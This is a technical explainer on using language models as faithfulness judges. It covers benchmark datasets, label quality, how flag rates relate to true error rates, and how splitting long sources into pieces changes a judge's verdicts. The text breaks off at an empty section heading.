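# LLM Autoraters for Faithfulness: Position Effects, Skewed Labels and the Estimation of Error Rates

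## What a faithfulness autorater does

Language models summarize long documents and answer questions from documents that a search system has fetched, but some of what they write has no basis in those documents. Checking every sentence by hand is slow and costly, so developers often have a second language model read the source and the generated text and return a verdict. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) calls this second model an autorater, short for automated rater. Much of the research literature calls it a judge. A faithfulness autorater checks only whether the source supports what the text asserts.

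When the source is long, moving the evidence for a claim to a different place in the input can change a judge's verdict on that claim. The share of claims that a judge rejects can also be a poor estimate of the share that lack support when supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones.

A small invented case shows the task. The source is a news item: "The council voted on Tuesday to spend £2 million on repairs to the Mill Street bridge. Work starts in March. Pedestrians will be able to cross throughout." A model summarises it in three sentences, and a judge labels each one:

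1. The council will spend £2 million on repairing the Mill Street bridge. (Supported)
2. People on foot can keep using the bridge during the work. (Supported)
3. The bridge dates from 1931. (Unsupported)

Each sentence is a claim, the three together are the response, and the model that wrote them is the system under evaluation. The second claim shares few words with the source, so the judge has to recognise a paraphrase. The third sounds typical of a news item but does not appear in this one.

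*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) defines the autorater as a function A(d, c) that takes a document d and a claim c and returns 1 if the document fully supports everything in the claim, and 0 otherwise. A claim therefore gets 0 if it is only partly supported, if the document contradicts it, or if it concerns something the document never mentions.

Real claims are often harder to check than the one about the bridge. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview. Lin says that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as outside their control, while Trippler accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. A model summarised this as airlines claiming that both are beyond their control while experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, and three of them hold. The fourth fails because Trippler agrees about the weather, which a judge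 can only discover by combining the two speakers' remarks.

### Faithfulness and truth

The Mill Street bridge may well date from 1931, but the third claim is unfaithful because nobody could learn it from the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of detection methods that need little compute, uses the standard distinction between faithfulness, the relation of a text to a provided source, and factuality, its relation to knowledge about the world. A false claim can also be faithful. If the reporter got the sum wrong, a summary that repeats £2 million is still faithful to the source.

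Prompts differ on whether outside knowledge can support a claim. The prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) forbids any new fact from the writing model's own knowledge, even if it is accurate. *HalluScan* (2026) tells its judge to check claims against the provided context and general knowledge, so the judge could accept the third claim using outside knowledge of the bridge's age.

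Human annotators face the same borderline cases. In FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries of 75 articles, annotators had a separate label, "Benign", for content that world knowledge supports but the article doesn't contain. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran their own judge on the 84 summaries with this label. It accepted 50 and rejected 34. How many of those verdicts are mistakes depends on whether Benign summaries count as consistent. The original FaithBench evaluation grouped them with the consistent ones, while Tamber and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

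### Two kinds of judge

The first kind is a general-purpose model with a prompt. The prompt in *MiniCheck* contains the document and the claim, explains that a claim is consistent if the document substantiates all the information in it, and tells the model to answer "yes" or "no". Other prompts require more than a label. The judge in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) returns a short record with a verdict, a reason and a field for abstaining.

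The second kind is a small model trained specifically for this task, and MiniCheck is the usual example. Tang and colleagues designed training examples to teach it to check every fact in a claim. They started from a claim written by a person and had GPT-3.5 split it into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. It then wrote a document that included all of these sentences, which gave a supported example. GPT-4 also wrote a new document with one of the sentences left out, so that one fact, and therefore the whole claim, would normally lose its support. The same claim appears with two similar documents and opposite labels. A companion procedure started with real articles and removed sentences from them.

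These two procedures yielded 14,000 examples. Together with 21,000 from an existing dataset on textual entailment (whether one text follows from another), they were used to train a model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, normally 0.5, turns the score into a label. Someone who finds the model too lenient can raise the threshold, which isn't possible with a judge that returns only "yes" or "no". Tang and colleagues found that most such checkers give scores near 0 or 1, though, so small adjustments may have little effect.

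In 2024 MiniCheck, a small model, nearly matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools human-labelled datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on supported and on unsupported claims, was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Labelling the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was trained on synthetic data from the open model Llama-3.1-405B and then took first place on the benchmark's public ranking, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

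GPT-5, a general model, has since overtaken specialised judges such as MiniCheck. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on six test sets by macro-F1, which weights the supported and unsupported classes equally. GPT-5 averaged 85.9, MiniCheck 81.4 and GPT-4o 78.0. The paper's own judge, trained from an open 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 83.7 and also returns the relevant evidence, the type of error and a corrected sentence. A judge with a high average can still be biased towards one class. On a harder benchmark by the same team, where the judge had to name the type of error, GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the error-free samples as error-free, compared with 85% for GPT-4o.

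### Four counts and the rates they give

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this sort of imbalance, so the table below gives counts. They come from Tamber and colleagues, who used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and included human annotations of other summaries of the same article in its prompt. The table counts whole summaries, but the arithmetic is the same for single claims.

| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
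|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 176 | 27 | 203 |
| Unsupported | 74 | 322 | 396 |
| Total | 250 | 349 | 599 |

The rows give the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity (q1) is the probability that the judge accepts something the source supports, here 176 out of 203, or 86.7%. Specificity (q0) is the probability that it rejects something the source doesn't support, here 322 out of 396, or 81.3%. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 84.0%. Their sum minus one, Youden's J, is 0.68. J is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge.

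The error rate, e, is the true share of unsupported items, as careful human labelling would find it. From the totals, it is 396 out of 599, or 66.1%. It is this high because FaithBench selects articles on which automatic detectors disagreed. The flag rate, F, is the share of items that the judge rejects, which is 349 out of 599, or 58.3%. The quantification bias is the flag rate minus the error rate. Here it is −7.8 percentage points, so the judge makes these systems look better than they are.

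*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of why sensitivity and specificity should be kept separate. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and it gives every system, good or bad, a perfect score.

In ordinary use, a developer runs the judge on thousands of new outputs and sees only the bottom row of the table, the numbers accepted and rejected, without the row totals. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, someone has to label a sample by hand, called the calibration set, and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts on the same items. The 599 summaries above could serve as a calibration set for similar summaries of similar articles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing q0, q1 and J with confidence intervals beside any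 judge score, and stating whether the score is raw or corrected.

Papers differ on which label they treat as the positive class. The definitions above use "supported", as Godbole and Jia do, and Lee and colleagues similarly use "correct". Many others reverse this. Tamber and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, so in their terms the 86.7% and the 81.3% are swapped. The judges in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) answer "True" when a text is hallucinated. Usage can even shift within a paper. *MiniCheck* codes supported claims as 1, but its introduction calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct. That reasoning only makes sense if a false positive is a supported claim flagged as unsupported. In Godbole and Jia's tables, a false positive is an unsupported claim that the judge accepted.

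### Finding errors and counting them

Editors, and products that warn their users, use these verdicts to identify unfaithful claims. Developers choosing between systems use them to estimate how often each one errs, commonly treating the flag rate as the error rate. Vectara, a company that sells document-search tools, ranks more than 130 models by the share of their summaries that its trained judge flags, and calls that share a hallucination rate. *HalluScan* likewise defines its hallucination score as one minus the share of claims that the judge accepts.

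A judge can estimate the rate of unsupported claims fairly well but be poor at identifying them, because its opposite mistakes offset each other in the total. Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4-turbo, a model from early 2024, on summaries of council meetings from six systems. It accepted 29.8% of the unsupported claims and rejected 7.8% of the supported ones. About 18 claims in 100 were unsupported, so for every 100 claims it missed about five bad ones and wrongly rejected about six good ones. Because these errors nearly offset each other, the share of claims it flagged was within 3.6 percentage points of the human figure for all six systems. But anyone using the flags to find errors would have missed almost a third of them, and about a third of the flagged claims would have been supported.

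The reverse happened with business descriptions that models had written from structured data. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught 82% of the unsupported claims and GPT-4-turbo caught 77%, and their balanced accuracies were only three points apart. Yet Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's flag rates differed from the human-labelled error rates by 13.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4-turbo. It had rejected 19% of the supported claims and missed too few unsupported ones to offset this. Such a gap is larger when errors are rare. A judge with the rates in the table above would flag about 17 summaries in 100 from a system that got only 5 wrong.

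### Two meanings of position bias

The phrase "position bias" covers two different faults. The more familiar one occurs in side-by-side comparison, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Some judges favour the first answer, or the second, regardless of quality. Rudd and colleagues list position among the known biases of autoraters, along with a preference for long answers and for the judge's own output. Swapping the two answers and running the judge again exposes the fault.

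A faithfulness judge usually assesses a single answer, so its position effect is a change in its verdict on a claim when the same evidence moves to a different part of the input. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested for this by rearranging the documents given to GPT-4o as a judge. On one set of news summaries, where the articles were originally in random order, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the most relevant article came first. The set has only 90 examples, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

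HalluScan presents claims to its judge in random order to reduce position bias. This does not address any bias from where the evidence appears in the source, because shuffling the claims does not move the evidence.

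## The benchmarks and the labels behind them

To evaluate a judge, researchers need claims that people have already checked against a source. Godbole and Jia took theirs from LLM-AggreFact to study error rates, and Wan and colleagues assembled LongFormFact to study position effects. Both collections pool datasets that other teams built for other purposes, and those teams' choices limit what researchers can learn about a judge from them.

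### LLM-AggreFact

Each item in LLM-AggreFact consists of a document, a claim and a human label. The first release, described in *MiniCheck*, pooled ten datasets. The maintainers have since added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Godbole and Jia treat RAGTruth's four parts as separate datasets because their inputs and tasks differ so much, which brings the total to 14.

The claims come from news summaries, summaries of interviews and meetings, answers by chatbots and search engines, and, in one dataset (WiCE), sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia. *MiniCheck* focuses on errors that models make unprompted, so it leaves out two well-known test sets, HaluEval and SummEdits, in which a model had inserted errors on request. It also leaves out FActScore, a set of short biographies, because the annotators could look up different articles from the ones a judge would see, and many labels therefore appeared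 wrong for the document supplied.

The pooled datasets used different labels, such as "partially supported", "refuted" and "irrelevant". The benchmark reduces these to "supported" and "unsupported", counting anything short of full support as unsupported. This rule helps explain some of the highest figures in the table below. In FactCheck-GPT, for example, a claim paired with an irrelevant passage counts as unsupported, even if it is true and another passage supports it. The dataset's 83% unsupported rate does not reliably show how often ChatGPT, which wrote the answers, gets things wrong.

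The table describes the validation set, which Godbole and Jia used. For RAGTruth, the source lengths are the whole-corpus figures from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and the last column is the unweighted mean of the six systems' error rates.

| Dataset | Source | Mean source length (words) | Label unit | Systems | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | News | 558 | Whole summary | 4 | 13 |
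| AggreFact-XSum | News | 374 | One-sentence summary | 2 | 49 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interviews | 990 | Sentence | 6 | 20 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Council meetings | 930 | Sentence | 6 | 18 |
| WiCE | Pages cited by Wikipedia | 1,622 | Sentence | Human writers | 67 |
| Reveal | Wikipedia paragraphs | 104 | Sentence | 3 | 77 |
| ClaimVerify | Pages cited by search engines | 1,874 | Sentence | 4 | 25 |
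| FactCheck-GPT | Retrieved passages | 100 | Single fact | 1 | 83 |
| ExpertQA | Cited or retrieved documents | 491 | Sentence | 6 | 22 |
| LFQA | Documents for long answers | 383 | Sentence | 6 | 43 |
| RAGTruth-CNN/DM | News | 648 | Sentence | 6 | 7 |
| RAGTruth-Recent News | News | 369 | Sentence | 6 | 8 |
| RAGTruth-MARCO | Search passages | 243 | Sentence | 6 | 5 |
| RAGTruth-Yelp | Business records and reviews | 354 | Sentence | 6 | 16 |

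Several "systems" in these benchmarks can share the same model. ExpertQA's six systems all use either GPT-4 or Bing Chat and differ mainly in how they find documents. LFQA's six systems come from three models.

### TofuEval and RAGTruth

Two of the datasets are especially useful for studying error rates because each has labelled output from six systems on the same kind of source.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) covers dialogue summaries, each focused on one topic from an interview or a city council meeting. Linguists labelled every summary sentence, and models of all sizes made many factual errors. The human-labelled error rates range from 18.6% to 20.4% for the interviews and from 11.8% to 22.4% for the meetings.

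RAGTruth is larger. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. That produced 17,790 responses. The models had three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages (the MARCO part);
- describing a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and a few customer reviews (Yelp);
- summarising news articles, some from an older collection (CNN/DM) and some recent.

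Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the exact words that the source did not support. In one answer about ultrasound scans, they marked the statement that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy. The source recommends that period for the scan but says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. Two people labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, and a third review settled large differences.

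Some of RAGTruth's rules are strict. A detail that is missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it is probably true. So does a statement that a business lacks a feature when the record leaves that field empty. Niu and colleagues gave both cases an extra tag so that users with a looser standard can remove them.

The RAGTruth labels in LLM-AggreFact give the models much lower hallucination rates than the original labels do. In the original corpus, 28% of GPT-4's business descriptions and 93% of Mistral-7B's contain at least one hallucination. Godbole and Jia's figures for the same task, which come from LLM-AggreFact, are 5.8% and 36.0%. The conversion to sentence labels must have left out some of the marked spans or some of the responses, though it is unclear which, so error rates from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

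### Few errors and few systems

Unsupported claims make up less than a quarter of the labels in nine of the 14 datasets, including ClaimVerify, whose share rounds up to 25%. This is realistic, since most of what current systems write from a document is supported, but it leaves few examples for measuring a judge's specificity. Only about 60 of AggreFact-CNN's 459 validation examples are unsupported. GPT-4-turbo rejected 29% of those, and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 41%.

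The problem is worse when all the claims come from a single good system. In the MARCO part of RAGTruth, annotators found only 0.6% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, so a developer testing how well a judge catches GPT-4's mistakes there would have almost no examples to use.

No dataset covers more than six systems, which makes it hard to test whether a judge ranks systems correctly. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, by 0.13. A single accidental swap therefore changes the score noticeably. Godbole and Jia point out that comparable studies in machine translation use 10 to 16 systems.

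Many of the systems are also too similar to rank. In the interview part of TofuEval, the human labels show no significant difference within any of the 15 pairs of systems, so a judge can err there only by reporting a difference, as GPT-4-turbo did for five pairs. In the council-meeting part, five of the 15 pairs differ significantly. Godbole and Jia recommend that future benchmarks label more responses to the same inputs, from more systems.

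### Longer sources

LLM-AggreFact is of little use for studying position effects. Its longest sources average under 1,900 words, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of the benchmark's datasets requires a judge to combine evidence from widely separated parts of a source. Wan and colleagues therefore collected eight sets of human-labelled summaries of longer texts, with 1,020 examples in all.

| Dataset | Source | Examples | Mean source length (words) | Label unit | Systems | Separate documents or sections |
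|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| MultiNews | News articles | 90 | 767 | Summary | 3 | Yes |
| QMSum | Meetings | 90 | 1,253 | Summary | 3 | No |
| GovReport | Government reports | 147 | 2,353 | Sentence | 2 | No |
| PubMed | Medical papers | 40 | 3,299 | Sentence | 2 | Yes |
| ArXiv | Scientific papers | 146 | 4,806 | Sentence | 2 | Yes |
| SQuALITY | Short stories | 40 | 5,946 | Sentence | 2 | No |
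| ChemSumm | Chemistry papers | 90 | 5,975 | Summary | 2 | Yes |
| DiverseSumm | News articles | 377 | 7,644 | Sentence | 4 | Yes |

Some annotators used a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no label. Wan and colleagues counted a summary as faithful only if it received the highest rating. Three of the datasets have one label for the whole summary, which doesn't identify which sentences are unfaithful.

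The last column matters most for work on position, because an experimenter can move evidence around only if the source comes in pieces. Five of the eight datasets have sources like this. In three of them, the pieces are sections of a scientific paper, so moving them also disturbs the order of the argument. The other two, MultiNews and DiverseSumm, have 467 examples in total, and their sources are separate articles that were already in random order. The labels don't identify the most important document, so Wan and colleagues estimated this from each document's similarity to the summary.

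Several of the sets are very small. If PubMed's 40 examples were evenly split between faithful and unfaithful, a single changed verdict would move a judge's balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. With an uneven split, a changed verdict in the rarer class would move it further. Five of the eight datasets contain only summaries from older models such as BART and PEGASUS, whose mistakes may differ from those of current models. Only DiverseSumm includes summaries from GPT-4.

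*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a much larger benchmark of errors in long reasoning, with over 100,000 annotated instances from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The labels record violations of six principles. Two of these, groundedness and factual consistency, are close to faithfulness, but others, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, are separate from it. Leading judges had difficulty finding subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. A judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to search in several steps before deciding did better than judges that answer in one step. The benchmark makes it harder to dismiss trouble with long inputs as a weakness of 2024 models. However, a low score on LRBench doesn't show that the position of the evidence affected the judge, because a judge can miss a subtle error for many reasons.

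### How reliable the labels are

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Two audits have tested that assumption, and both found a substantial number of mistakes.

The earlier audit, in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), covers AggreFact, the source of the CNN and XSum parts of LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 had rejected 101 summaries that annotators had labelled consistent, and an annotator read its explanation for each one. In 80 cases the explanation identified a real error, at least in part. The paper concludes that at least 6% of AggreFact's samples are mislabelled.

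That is a minimum, because they checked only one kind of disagreement. They did not look at summaries that GPT-4 had accepted, where a label could be wrong in either direction. However, the annotator started from a model's argument that the summary was wrong, and a persuasive argument may have swayed the annotator in some borderline cases.

Missed errors like these affect any estimate of a judge's bias. Suppose the human labels miss real errors in 6% of all items and are otherwise correct. A perfect judge would flag those items too, so its flag rate would be six points above the human-labelled error rate, and it would seem to overestimate the error rate. Many of the biases that Godbole and Jia report are smaller than six points.

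Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited a wider range of data, covering the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three others. They first had a model read each claim without its document and remove those too vague to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples, partly because most of the datasets split responses into single sentences, which often depend on the sentence before. They then removed claims that merely copied the document and kept a sample of 1,749 with equal numbers of supported and unsupported labels.

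Four language models then checked every claim. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the examples. Three further model judges examined whether the reasoning behind these disagreements was complete, logical and sound, and an example went forward only if all three approved. Two of the paper's authors read each of the remaining 344 examples, taking about four minutes per example, and resolved many of their disagreements in a second round.

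They found 117 wrong labels, or 6.7% of the sample, and 159 ambiguous cases, or 9.1%. The models were wrong in the other 68 cases. One ambiguous case depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Readers who know the nickname would accept the claim, but others might not. About one example in six therefore had a wrong or debatable label, even after the vague claims were removed. This is also a minimum, because nobody inspected the examples where all four models agreed with the original annotator.

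The sample was balanced at first, with about 870 supported and 870 unsupported claims. After Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, it had 897 supported claims and 693 unsupported ones. The balance changed most in AggreFact-CNN, where the unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 and the supported ones rose from 47 to 62. Only a correction can add a supported example, so the auditors must have judged nearly a third of the original "unsupported" labels there to be wrong. In each half of TofuEval, the unsupported examples fell from 50 to just over 30.

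This need not contradict Laban and colleagues' finding that AggreFact's annotators were too lenient, because the two audits examined different groups of labels. Annotators can miss some errors while objecting to harmless wording elsewhere. How much these mistakes change a dataset's error rate depends on how common each label is. In the full AggreFact-CNN set, only 13% of summaries are labelled unsupported. If a third of those labels are wrong, correcting them lowers the error rate by about four points. Real errors in just 5% of the summaries labelled supported would cancel that drop. Nobody has measured both kinds of mistake on an unbalanced sample, so it isn't known whether the published human error rates are too high or too low overall.

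Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the judges. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model fell from second of nine to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to help find the errors from this ranking. However, the method looks for mistakes only where the verdicts of large language models differ from the label, which may favour other large models that judge similarly.

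### Two public leaderboards

Public leaderboards use judges to score new outputs, which usually have no human labels to compare with. In FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024, a model must write a long response to a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judges first disqualify responses that fail to address the request, then count each remaining response as accurate only if the document supports all of it.

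FACTS Grounding originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as judges and averaged their scores over all examples. It has since become one of four parts of a larger suite, with a revised test and newer judges. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 do most of the judging across the suite, and their scores are again averaged.

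An average of this kind is still a raw score, and its bias is the average of the judges' biases. If one judge is four points too lenient and another is four points too harsh, their biases cancel out, but if both are too lenient, the average is too, and testing on more examples won't fix that. Using judges from different companies dilutes any preference a judge has for its own company's models, which is useful here because Gemini and GPT models are also among those ranked.

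In the suite's main results, published in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored between 69% and 70%, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way, so their order means little. A response of any length fails if it contains one unsupported claim or doesn't do what the user asked, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of a model's claims were unsupported.

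Vectara's hallucination leaderboard is simpler because it uses only one judge, the company's own. The published rate is also a raw figure, that judge's flag rate, and there is no second judge whose errors might offset its own. Vectara has also revised the test set, so rates from before and after the change are based on different articles. A model's rate can therefore change even if the model and the judge stay the same.

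## Whole document or pieces: how a long source is given to the judge

Current general models can read even the longest source in FACTS Grounding in one pass, but some small trained judges take only about 500 tokens at a time, so their users have to split long sources first.

A judge can check each claim against the whole source or against pieces of it. In the second method, a program cuts the source at natural boundaries, such as the start of a new article or section, or after a fixed number of tokens. The judge checks the claim against each piece, and a rule merges the answers into one verdict. Checking eight sentences against ten articles takes 8 calls with the whole source and 80 if each article is a piece. The calls with pieces are shorter, but Wan and colleagues still paid about $80 for their GPT-4o runs with pieces, compared with $37 for the whole-source runs.

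The usual merging rule is the maximum. In the notation of Godbole and Jia, for a document d cut into K pieces,

A(d, c) = max A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c), for k = 1, …, K.

The judge therefore accepts the claim if it finds support in at least one piece, since one supporting piece is enough for the whole source to support the claim. Suppose ten articles cover the council meeting about the Mill Street bridge and only one mentions the £2 million. A perfect judge returns 1 for that article and 0 for the other nine. The maximum is 1, which is correct. The mean is 0.1, so the claim fails at a cut-off of 0.5, and the minimum is 0 because not every article mentions the sum.

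The maximum rule assumes that all the evidence for a claim is in one piece. This fails for the claim "The £2 million repairs start in March" if the news item is split after its first sentence. One piece then contains the sum and the purpose, and the other contains "Work starts in March" without identifying the work. Neither piece supports the whole claim, although the complete item does.

### The comparison on LongFormFact

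Wan and colleagues compared these procedures on the eight datasets of LongFormFact. In three of them, each source is a single piece, so the merging rule makes no difference. The table also gives the average for the other five, calculated from the published scores. All figures are balanced accuracy, and each summary's score is the mean of its sentences' scores.

| Procedure | GPT-4o, all eight | GPT-4o, five with pieces | MiniCheck, all eight | MiniCheck, five with pieces |
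|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole source | 64.1 | 62.1 | – | – |
| Fixed-length pieces, maximum | – | – | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Natural boundaries, maximum | 63.3 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| Natural boundaries, mean | 59.9 | 55.5 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Natural boundaries, minimum | 57.8 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 51.7 |

Even the best of these figures, a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. It corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.28, compared with 0.68 for o3-mini on the FaithBench summaries. The two smallest datasets also raise the average considerably. GPT-4o scored 80.1% on PubMed and 76.7% on SQuALITY, but averaged 59.4% on the other six. On DiverseSumm, by far the largest dataset, it scored 57.4% with the whole source and 53.0% with the maximum rule.

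The 0.8-point gap between the whole source and the maximum rule is too small to be meaningful. On the three datasets where each source is a single piece, the two procedures should give GPT-4o the same input, yet its scores differed by 1.6 to 3.9 points, in both directions. The mean and the minimum did clearly worse overall, as expected, but not in every case. On DiverseSumm, for example, GPT-4o did better with the mean than with the maximum.

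It is also doubtful whether natural boundaries help. In the main comparison, MiniCheck scores 59.6% with fixed-length pieces and 63.3% with natural boundaries, and Wan and colleagues conclude from this that judging only the relevant context is important. But the 59.6% was computed by taking the maximum over a summary's sentences, so one supported sentence can give the whole summary a high score, while the 63.3% was computed with the mean. When both use the mean, fixed-length pieces score 62.3% and natural boundaries 63.3%. When both use the minimum, fixed-length pieces score higher, at 63.5% to 62.3%.

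A further test of piece size is harder to interpret. On six of the datasets, GPT-4o scored 59.6% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, 53.7% with 2,048, 49.6% with 4,096 and 51.0% with 8,192. The meeting transcripts in QMSum average about 1,250 words, so most should fit whole into a piece of 8,192 tokens, yet GPT-4o scored 50.0% on them with pieces of that size and 64.3% with the whole source. Something other than piece size must have differed between those two runs. The row for natural boundaries in the same test, 52.8%, matches the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge. GPT-4o's scores in the main comparison average 58.3% on these six datasets.

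### A judge restricted to 500 tokens

Godbole and Jia ran a cleaner test, changing only the way one judge received the source. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can process every source in LLM-AggreFact whole. They ran it on whole sources and on 500-token pieces with the maximum rule, then compared the verdicts on sources longer than 500 words. The table shows five of the 12 datasets and the unweighted mean of all 12. In each cell, the first figure is for the whole source and the second is for pieces.

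| Dataset | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Claims accepted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WiCE | 84.4 → 63.3 | 86.5 → 90.6 | 36.7 → 27.1 |
| RAGTruth-Yelp | 80.9 → 71.5 | 82.7 → 85.9 | 71.6 → 63.1 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 → 83.0 | 24.4 → 37.8 | 89.7 → 79.8 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 90.6 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 69.6 | 80.8 → 72.7 |
| ClaimVerify | 90.3 → 89.9 | 58.8 → 59.3 | 78.4 → 78.0 |
| Mean of all 12 | 86.5 → 79.3 | 64.3 → 69.0 | 74.2 → 68.3 |

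When the source was split into pieces, the judge called claims supported about 6 percentage points less often than when it was given whole. It wrongly rejected more supported claims and caught more unsupported ones. These changes partly offset each other, so balanced accuracy fell by only about one point on average, which hides how much the judge's behaviour changed.

The largest loss was on WiCE, whose Wikipedia sentences often contain several facts that may come from different parts of the cited page. A long source isn't enough to cause a loss, since ClaimVerify's sources are even longer on average and its figures barely changed. This may be because a search engine's answer tends to paraphrase one passage at a time.

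Splitting the source into pieces also changes the estimated error rate. On the interview summaries in TofuEval, the judge's flag rate was below the human-labelled error rate for all six systems when it read whole interviews, by an average of 2.4 points, and above it for all six when it read pieces, by an average of 5.3 points. If a developer switched from whole interviews to pieces, the systems would appear to get worse by nearly eight points.

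### Finding claims that depend on several pieces

To check that scattered evidence was responsible, Godbole and Jia needed a way to find the claims that cutting might affect. They used ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in a text. Their score, R2-diff, is the ROUGE-2 precision for the whole document minus the highest value for any single piece:

R2-diff = R2(d, c) − max R2(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c).

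Suppose a claim has ten word pairs, eight of which appear somewhere in the document. If the piece with the most matches contains five of them, R2-diff is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If one piece contains all eight, R2-diff is zero.

Among claims with a positive R2-diff, more than 10% changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets when the judge got pieces instead of the whole document. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5%. Among claims with an R2-diff of zero, fewer than 10% changed on 9 of the 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia attribute these changes to noise in the judge's predictions.

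The score is easy to compute and needs no human labels, so it is a practical way to choose claims to inspect by hand. However, it depends only on wording. A claim that combines two distant passages in different words can score zero, and a common word pair such as "in the" can make the score positive when all the real evidence is in one place.

### Why the maximum rule did not accept too much

A calculation suggests that splitting the source into pieces should have had the opposite effect. Suppose a judge wrongly finds support for an unsupported claim in 5% of pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent. With ten pieces, the chance that it rejects the claim every time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The maximum rule therefore accepts about 40% of unsupported claims, and specificity drops from 95% to about 60%. In general, with K pieces and a false-support rate of p per piece, the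 share accepted is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Supported claims also get more chances to be accepted, so sensitivity should rise.

In the 500-token test, both rates moved in the opposite direction, partly because there were few pieces. A council meeting in TofuEval averages 930 words, or about three pieces, for which the same formula gives 14% instead of 40%.

Errors on different pieces are also unlikely to be independent. Most pieces concern something else, and a competent judge will rarely find support for the claim in them. The judge is most likely to find false support in the piece that the claim distorts. If a summary gives £3 million and the source gives £2 million, a judge that overlooks the difference in the relevant piece would probably overlook it in the whole document too, so splitting the document adds few new errors.

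Cutting the source into pieces can also prevent some errors. For example, an unsupported claim may attach one speaker's name to another speaker's proposal. A judge that relies on shared wording may accept the claim when given the whole transcript, which contains both the name and the proposal. If no single piece contains both, the judge rejects the claim because half of it is missing. The same effect would both raise specificity and lower sensitivity, although Godbole and Jia did not test it directly.

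The council-meeting figures fit this account. The judge accepted 36.3% of the unsupported claims when given whole sources and 30.4% when given pieces. With three independent pieces, a false-support rate of about 11% per piece would give 30.4%, and 11% is far below the whole-source rate. The error in the calculation is applying the whole-source rate to each piece.

None of this shows that the maximum rule is safe for very long sources. A source of 100,000 tokens makes 200 pieces of this size. If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly finds support in just 0.5% of pieces would still accept 63% of unsupported claims. The sources in LLM-AggreFact are far too short to test this.

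### Judging the pieces, then the whole

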